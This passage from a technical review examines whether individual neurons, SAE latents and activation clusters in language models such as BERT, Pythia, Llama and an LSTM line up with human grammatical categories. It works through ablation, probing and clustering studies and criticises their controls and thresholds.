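Suppose a neuron was listed for 600 of the 2,400 fragments. We would expect 250 of these to come before nouns, 250 before verbs, 62.5 before adjectives and 37.5 before adverbs. If the real counts are 285, 215, 60 and 40, $\chi^2$ is 10.1, which is above the cut-off of 7.8, so the neuron passes. But it contributes to 28.5% of noun predictions and 21.5% of verb predictions, and that difference is too small to justify calling it a noun neuron. In total, 5,228 neurons passed, or 1.1% of those in the model.

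Saki Norouzi and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer to predict the part of speech of the next word. Its inputs recorded which of the chosen neurons were among the top 5% of contributors on that text fragment, rather than the neurons' activations. The last layer's classifier used 97 neurons and had an accuracy of 0.91, and the average over all layers was 0.84. Always answering "noun" would score about 0.42.

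However, these inputs already contain information about the answer, because how much each neuron contributes depends on the word the model predicts. A probe trained on activations doesn't get this information, so the 0.91 is hard to compare with the probe accuracies in earlier sections.

In the ablation test, they disabled all 5,228 neurons at once and counted how often the predicted next word changed its part of speech. For comparison, they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer:

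| Original prediction | Random neurons disabled | Chosen neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 4.1% | 59.2% |
| Verb | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Adverb | 0.85% | 37% |
| Noun | 4.9% | 22.3% |
| Average | 3.6% | 41.2% |

The chosen neurons matter for the model's predictions, but the test doesn't show that "noun" neurons affect only noun predictions. Disabling the neurons chosen for nouns could account for most of the change in verb predictions. To check this, we would have to disable the neurons for each part of speech separately and measure the effect on predictions for all four.

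The test also counted only changes in part of speech, so it could not show whether the damaged model still wrote sensible English. If the model defaulted to the most common parts of speech, for example, noun predictions would change least, as they did here.

The random neurons are a weak control because a typical random neuron contributes little to predictions, while Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose neurons that often contribute strongly. They could have used a better control from their data, the 1,395 neurons that contributed often but failed the chi-squared test. If disabling the chosen neurons did much more damage than disabling an equal number of these, that would be good evidence that the chosen neurons are linked to parts of speech.

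The label here also describes the next word rather than the current one. A verb neuron in the earlier sections fires on verbs, whereas these neurons help the model predict a verb and may do so while it processes "to" or "they". Arora and colleagues list a neuron in Llama 3.1 that fires before forms of "be" in several languages. Comparing its firing with the current word's part of speech would not reveal this pattern.

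Finally, removing ambiguous fragments probably made the classifier's task easier. Many ordinary contexts allow several parts of speech. For example, "she was" could continue with "tall", "running" or "often". The filter may also have reduced the effect of ablation, since a model that strongly predicts one part of speech should be harder to shift to another.

The results of Saki Norouzi and colleagues are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues because the two studies selected neurons differently. Huang and colleagues chose neurons by descriptions of when they fire and found that they had little effect on the output. Saki Norouzi and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on the output and then confirmed that effect. Neither study shows that a neuron that fires on a part of speech is also the one the model uses for it.

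### Gender units in an LSTM

*Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2025) reports a closer match between a unit and a grammatical category, in an older type of network called an LSTM. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries information forward in memory cells, so its units are not neurons in the sense used here. The researchers trained eight small LSTMs, each with 1,300 units, on French Wikipedia.

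Researchers removed one unit at a time and tested whether the model still preferred "la robe est bleue" ("the dress is blue") to the same sentence with the masculine "bleu". In each model, between one and five units were critical. Removing a single one lowered accuracy by over 40% in some sentences where another noun stood between the subject and the adjective. The same units were needed for agreement with participles, as in "la robe est tombée" ("the dress fell"), so they aren't specific to adjectives. The gender units' activity also fits their label, because they respond at the noun and keep the gender information until the model uses it.

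Even here, the match is only partial, since removing the gender units disrupted agreement with feminine nouns but left masculine agreement largely intact. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default, which the model stores in a more spread-out way. But if a unit's value is far from zero on feminine nouns and close to zero on masculine ones, setting it to zero would barely affect masculine agreement, even if the model uses the unit for both. One could test this by replacing the unit's value on a masculine noun with its value on a feminine noun. If the model uses the unit for both genders, it should then give the masculine noun a feminine adjective.

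### How redundancy hides a neuron's role

When several neurons do the same job, removing one may not change the model's prediction. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score of "are", and "is" would lead by 1 without them. With all three, "are" leads by 5. If we remove one, "are" still leads by 3. Testing each neuron separately would suggest that none of them matters, but removing all three changes the prediction to "is".

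Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B that make the model predict a word beginning with a vowel after "an" (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is 0 if the predicted probabilities stay the same. It is about 0.7 if a word that the model was certain of drops to 50%. To see how the six work together, they switched off nearly all other MLP neurons in those layers and then removed members of the group:

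| Removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The neurons in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| The neurons in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest. On its own, it reduces the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing it from the full group makes almost no difference, so ablating only this neuron would not have revealed its role.

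The six neurons match their label well as a group. Shilov and colleagues looked for prompts on which removing all six changed the prediction and keeping them was enough to preserve it. Of the 20,339 prompts they found, 99.7% ended in the article "an". Testing whether the group is enough also helps with the problem of controls, since neurons that are merely influential in general would be unlikely to preserve the prediction by themselves.

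Some groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues also found small groups for only part of the model's behaviour. Their groups, of up to 128 neurons, accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups.

Later layers can also make up for damage in earlier ones. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* reports that zeroing the selected grammar units in attention layers and MLP blocks together lowered accuracy by only about 3%, partly for this reason.

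Neurons with opposite effects can also hide each other's roles. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reduced subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B to 18 neurons and one attention head, which did nearly as well as a set with about 6,000 times as many neurons. Some of the 18 promote the correct verb form and others seem to oppose it, so if we removed one of each, the two effects could cancel out. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) had found a similar pattern. A few neurons strongly favoured the correct form and many more weakly opposed it, so the model as a whole showed only a weak preference.

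Training a model after the ablation gives it another chance to compensate for the disabled neurons. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, disabled neurons that responded to agents (the people or things that perform an action) and then trained the models to answer questions such as "Who took a walk?". The score on agents fell by 2.9 points in the smallest of their four models but rose by 14.4 in the largest. They conclude that these neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones.

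However, this test shows whether a model needs the neurons to learn the task, not whether it was using them before. The scores also come from a single run per model and look like counts out of about 100 questions, so the drop of 2.9 points may be a difference of only three answers. Griffiths and Musolesi found a similar trend in GPT-2 and Pythia with five runs each, which makes the change with model size more credible than the individual figures.

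## Whether models form categories of their own

The experiments so far start from a human label and look for neurons or latents that match it. Researchers can also start by grouping words by their activations alone and then check which human categories the groups resemble. If a model sorts words roughly as linguists do, many of the groups should consist almost entirely of, say, nouns or past-tense verbs.

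### Clusters in BERT

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered about 210,000 word occurrences from news text by their vectors in BERT's last layer, comparing whole layer outputs rather than single neurons. They left out closed-class words such as "the" and words that occurred only once or more than ten times.

The clustering starts with every occurrence in a group of its own and repeatedly merges two groups, until 1,000 remain. At each step, it chooses the merger that adds least to the spread within groups. If two groups have $n_a$ and $n_b$ members and averages $m_a$ and $m_b$, merging them costs

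$$\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a + n_b} \lVert m_a - m_b \rVert^2$$

The clustering method gives a penalty of 2 for merging two single words at a distance of 2, but a penalty of 50 for merging two groups of 100 words at a distance of 1. It therefore avoids very large groups, and it would probably split nouns into many clusters even if BERT clearly separated them from all other words.

A cluster $C$ matched a human category $H$ if at least 90% of its members had that label:

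$$\frac{|C \cap H|}{|C|} \geq 0.9$$

This corresponds to a neuron's precision and doesn't require recall. A cluster of German place names matches the proper noun tag even though it contains very few of the sample's proper nouns. The average cluster has 210 members, so if the sample contained 50,000 nouns, a cluster of that size made up entirely of nouns would contain about 0.4% of them.

Of the 1,000 clusters, 30% matched a part-of-speech tag, 23% matched a pattern of capitalisation, and 10% matched a tag for meaning (a cluster could match several). The part-of-speech tags belong to the Penn Treebank's detailed set, which has six tags for verbs alone. When Dalvi and colleagues merged them into nine coarse tags, the share of clusters that matched one rose from 30% to 50%. Some clusters had failed to match only because they mixed several verb forms. A classifier built on BERT itself assigned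 the tags, so the match may look slightly better than it is.

Three annotators also examined 279 of the clusters and could invent their own labels. They found 87% of the clusters meaningful and used 174 different labels. Of these, 152 described meaning, 10 described word structure and only one described syntax. For example, BERT's vectors separated decimal numbers in percentages ("9.6%") from those in sums of money ("9.6 billion euros"), although both have the same part-of-speech tag.

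Clusters of activations can match part-of-speech tags poorly even when the activations contain part-of-speech information. Suppose nouns and verbs differ by 3 in one dimension, while two topics differ by 1 in each of 100 others. The squared distance is 9 between a noun and a verb on the same topic, and 100 between two nouns on different topics. Clustering would group the words by topic, but a probe could use the one dimension to separate nouns from verbs perfectly.

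### How the match depends on the rules

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied the same 90% rule to seven models from 2018 to 2020, with 1,000 clusters in each layer. The last column counts clusters that matched any human category, including shared spelling and capitalisation:

| Model | Detailed part-of-speech tags | Coarse part-of-speech tags | Any category |
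|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, cased | 13% | 42% | 47.2% |
| BERT, uncased | 16% | 43% | 50.4% |
| Multilingual BERT | 26% | 53% | 66.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 24% | 47% | 72.4% |
| RoBERTa | 18% | 43% | 50.1% |
| ALBERT | 17% | 42% | 51.6% |
| XLNet | 17% | 39% | 43.6% |

The figure for cased BERT is 13% here and 30% in the earlier study, mainly because the figures here are averages over all layers. Lower layers group words more by spelling, and part-of-speech clusters become common only in higher layers. Spelling also explains much of the high overall match in the two multilingual models, whose tokenizers split words into more pieces. The last column is therefore a poor measure of how much grammar a model has learned.

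Sajjad and colleagues found similar trends when they used 600 clusters, but they kept the threshold at 90%. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, used 95% and report the same patterns at lower and higher thresholds. The clearest figures are for CodeBERT, a model trained on computer code. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, compared 350 clusters with syntax labels and found 332, 328 and 314 matches at thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95%. After the model was trained further to recognise programming languages, there were 308, 295 and 273. English word classes are less clear-cut than program syntax, so the threshold could matter more for them.

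The choice of tags probably matters more than the threshold. Merging the tags tripled the match for cased BERT without any change to the model. The rule also doesn't measure how many labels have a matching cluster. In CodeBERT, 94% of the clusters matched some label at the 90% threshold, but only half of the labels had a matching cluster.

Small clusters can match a linguistic label by chance. If 60% of the words in a sample are nouns, two words picked at random will both be nouns 36% of the time, but 20 words picked at random will include at least 18 nouns only about 0.4% of the time. Sajjad and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters partly to avoid very small ones, and Durrani and colleagues counted only clusters with more than five different words.

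Further training can rearrange the clusters. In BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters matched a part-of-speech tag. After Durrani and colleagues trained the model to tag parts of speech, this figure rose to about 84%. After they trained it to classify the sentiment of sentences instead, the match in the final layers fell below 5%. How much the model groups words by part of speech seems to depend on how useful this is for the task.

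### Categories from a yes-or-no task

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, used a method between probing and clustering. They trained a probe to decide only whether a phrase names something, such as a person, place or date, without saying which. The probe had 32 unlabelled classes, each with its own list of weights $W_i$, and combined their scores:

$$P(\text{name}) = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i \cdot x}\right)$$

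Here $x$ represents the phrase and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. A high score from any one class is enough for a "yes", so the training labels don't determine which class should respond to which names. Two more loss terms encourage the probe to use many classes overall but only one for each phrase.

They ran the same test on pairs of words, asking only whether a grammatical relation connects them. The scores compare the resulting classes in BERT-large with the human ones, using a version of F1 for groups:

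| | Trained on the detailed labels | Trained on yes or no | Everything in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of name | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

A probe trained with labels for the human relations scores 0.84, so BERT's activations contain enough information to distinguish them. But training without those labels mostly produces other distinctions, which also depend on the model. ELMo, an older model based on LSTMs, kept people apart from other names, while BERT grouped them with countries and nationalities. Michael and colleagues don't treat either grouping as an error, because they don't consider any set of categories the correct one.

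### Shared neurons in a model of Python code

Wilam examined what else elements of Python have in common when they share MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B. Because Python is a programming language, the findings may not apply to English. For each of 169 elements, Wilam selected the 5% of neurons with the largest response, measured the overlap for all 14,196 pairs, and clustered the elements by overlap.

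The clusters mostly followed the inventory, meaning the kind of item an element is, such as a keyword or the built-in name of a function or an error. Purity is the share of a cluster's members that belong to the category:

| Category | Elements | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Names of errors (exceptions) | 69 | 1.00 |
| Names of warnings | 12 | 1.00 |
| Built-in functions | 43 | 0.86 |
| Built-in types | 26 | 0.73 |
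| Comprehensions | 4 | 1.00 |

Comprehensions, which build a collection from a loop inside an expression, were the only grammatical family among the clusters. The clusters didn't recover the distinction between statements and expressions, which is basic to Python's grammar, or the class of compound statements, such as loops and conditions. Some constructs that do similar things shared neurons despite belonging to different categories. For example, the deletion statement `del` and the built-in function `delattr`, which deletes an attribute, had an overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.05 expected by chance.

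However, only 26 of the 169 elements belong to the grammar, and the other 143 are built-in names. A grammatical class with a few members is harder to detect than a class of 69 error names. Error names also tend to appear in the same places in Python code, after `raise` or `except`, so their shared neurons might partly reflect position. The result is good evidence that this model's neurons group built-in names by kind, but weaker evidence that they don't reflect grammar.

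### Human categories spread over many units

Several explanations fit these results and the mismatches of single neurons. The explanation closest to traditional linguistics is that models have the human categories but store each one across many neurons. The three polysemantic neurons whose sum singles out "social security" show that this can happen. Wilam's probes also support this explanation, since they distinguished `for` in a loop from `for` in a comprehension with a median accuracy of 0.999.

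The best reply is that a probe can find a category that the model doesn't have. Wilam also trained probes on an untrained network with random weights. The probes on its MLP neurons still separated Python elements from the same tokens in other roles with a median accuracy of 0.80. Part of a probe's success must therefore come from information in the input and from the probe's training.

Some categories are also much easier to recover than others. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, trained probes to reconstruct which words of a sentence are grammatically connected, without using the names of the relations. The probes found passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was chased", very well but did poorly on adverbial clauses, such as "because I forgot them", though these are about as frequent. In five models, the probes did worse on relations that span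 longer distances and on those whose main words vary more. A model with fully abstract versions of these relations should depend less on which words fill them.

For verbs, a good test would be to train a probe on some verbs and apply it to others. If the probe failed on the new verbs, or if shifting the activations along its direction never changed the model's predictions as expected, there would be little reason to think the model has a general verb category spread over its neurons.

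### Divisions that differ from the human ones

Models may divide language into different categories than linguists do. Gurnee and colleagues found two Pythia neurons that separate passive verbs from most other verbs, and BERT's clusters separate percentages from money. Michael and colleagues found that both of their models grouped numbers up to about seven with words like "third", apart from larger numbers. When Vigneaux and colleagues grouped relations by how recovery changes with distance, articles and adjectives fell into the same large group as subjects and objects.

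Dalvi and colleagues offer a more direct comparison. A probe needed 19 neurons (here, dimensions of BERT's layer outputs) for a category taken from a cluster of Muslim names, but 74 for the human category "person". The smaller number is weak evidence that the cluster is closer to how BERT stores names, because the cluster's examples were bound to be easy to separate. The researchers had expanded the cluster with a classifier trained on BERT's activations and kept only the examples it classified with at least 97% confidence.

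Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) argue in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* that each neuron has its own "synthetic" category, built from parts of the categories of neurons in the previous layer. Tokens that belong to several of these parts at once should activate the neuron most strongly. If so, a neuron that appears polysemantic would have a coherent category that humans don't share.

One study took the 100 tokens with the highest average activation for each neuron in the second MLP layer of GPT-2 XL. It then identified which of these tokens the neuron shared with its most strongly connected neurons in the first layer, and measured how similar each of the 100 tokens' input embeddings was to those of each group of shared tokens. In 78% of 614 neurons, the ten most activating tokens were closer to the shared tokens than the ten least activating of the 100. But the average difference in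 cosine similarity was only 0.027, and the difference was statistically significant in just 23% of the neurons.

They also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.85 between activation and similarity, but these are for an "average neuron" that combines 612 real ones. Averaging removes the variation between neurons, so a weak tendency in each neuron can produce a strong correlation in the average.

The choice of layers and tokens weakens the argument further. In *Neuropsychology of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) explain that they kept to the first two layers for simplicity, and acknowledge that tokens with high average activations are less sensitive to context. Neurons in these early layers receive something close to the input embeddings. Because a neuron computes a weighted sum, tokens that activate it strongly will tend to have similar embeddings, whether or not it has a category of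 its own. An average over contexts also can't distinguish "drink" as a noun from "drink" as a verb, as a part-of-speech label does. The study therefore provides little evidence about grammatical categories in later layers.

A more general objection is that many of the supposedly new categories are parts or combinations of familiar ones, as percentages are a kind of number. When Sajjad and colleagues let a cluster combine up to three part-of-speech tags, the match for cased BERT rose from 13% to 38%, although combinations are also more likely to match by chance. The clustering method also determines some of the boundaries between categories.

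If a model has formed a category of its own, that category should predict which new words make the neuron fire, and a similar category should appear when researchers retrain the model from a different random start. A proposed category that fails both tests is more likely to be a pattern in the researcher's sample.

### Neurons as the wrong unit

A third possibility is that we shouldn't expect a single neuron to represent any category, human or not. Wilam found that the neurons that responded most strongly to `for` loops were concentrated among those that also respond strongly to many other elements. The neurons for each element were also still changing late in training, although Wilam found that the model's behaviour had settled. If different neurons can support the same behaviour at different times, the match between one neuron and a label may depend partly on when training stopped.

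But switching from neurons to SAE latents hasn't removed the mismatch with linguistic labels. Bondielli and colleagues found that about three of their 17 part-of-speech groups of SAE latents fired on each noun. Some single neurons, such as the French neuron in Pythia, also match their labels well, and the privileged basis argument gives a reason to expect that neurons will sometimes be meaningful.

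The obvious experiment is to compare neurons, latents and other directions in one model on the same treebank labels, using the same thresholds and the same amount of searching. If the best neurons matched the labels as well as the best alternatives, we could no longer attribute the mismatch to studying neurons instead of latents or other directions.

### Graded and conventional labels

The labels themselves may also be questionable. Haspelmath (2010), in *Comparative Concepts and Descriptive Categories in Crosslinguistic Studies*, distinguishes the categories of a particular language from the concepts that linguists define to compare languages. The English adjective, for example, is a category of English grammar, and adjectives in another language may behave quite differently. Universal Dependencies uses the same 17 tags for every language, so they work much like Haspelmath's comparative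 concepts. There is no obvious reason why training a model to predict text would lead it to learn categories that linguists designed for comparison.

Word classes can also have unclear boundaries within one language. *The Category Squish* (Ross, 1972) arranges English words on a scale from verbs through participles and adjectives to nouns, with passive participles next to adjectives. A treebank has to divide this scale somewhere, and a neuron that divides it at a slightly different point will seem to make errors on words like "married".

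Psychologists have found that membership in everyday categories is also a matter of degree. Pichat and colleagues describe the theory that people judge membership by similarity to a typical example, the prototype. Suppose the prototype has properties 1, 2, 3 and 4. An item with only properties 1 and 2 and an item with only 3 and 4 can both belong to the category, although they share none of these properties. A neuron can represent this category by giving each property a weight of 1, with a bias of −1.5 and a firing threshold of 0. Both items produce a sum of 0.5, so the neuron fires. An item with only one of the properties produces −0.5, so the neuron does not fire.

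Most words have clear labels, since annotators of the Penn Treebank disagreed on the tags of only 4 to 7% of them. So unclear labels can't explain why a neuron for compounds fires on the start of the German word "Schönheit". Researchers could compare the neuron's false alarm rate on words whose tags annotators dispute with its rate on words whose tags they agree on. If the rates were about the same, unclear labels would not be the cause of the false alarms.

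### Several explanations in one model

The four explanations can all be right if none is taken to cover every neuron. The "social security" neurons fit the explanation that a category is spread over several units, and the two Pythia verb neurons fit the explanation that models categorize differently than linguists do. A neuron whose firings make sense only as part of a larger direction is the wrong unit to label. A neuron that fires on both "requested information" and "married women" may fail to match a label only because of a labeling convention.

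They can even apply to different firings of the same neuron. The invented passive-verb neuron from earlier had 1,980 false alarms:

| False alarms | Number | Share | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past participles that modify a noun | 540 | 27% | The label draws the boundary of "passive" too narrowly |
| "By" after a passive verb | 230 | 12% | The model groups words by construction instead of part of speech |
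| Nouns and all other tokens | 1,210 | 61% | Several neurons share the category, or a single neuron is the wrong unit |

Each row needs its own test. We could apply a second annotation scheme that counts the participles as passive, and test "by" in sentences where it doesn't follow a passive verb. For the remaining 1,210 tokens, we could add the activations of other neurons that fire on passive verbs. If the sum is high on passives but low on these tokens, the neurons together identify passives. If no combination of neurons separates passives from these tokens, the model may not have a general category of passive verbs at that layer.
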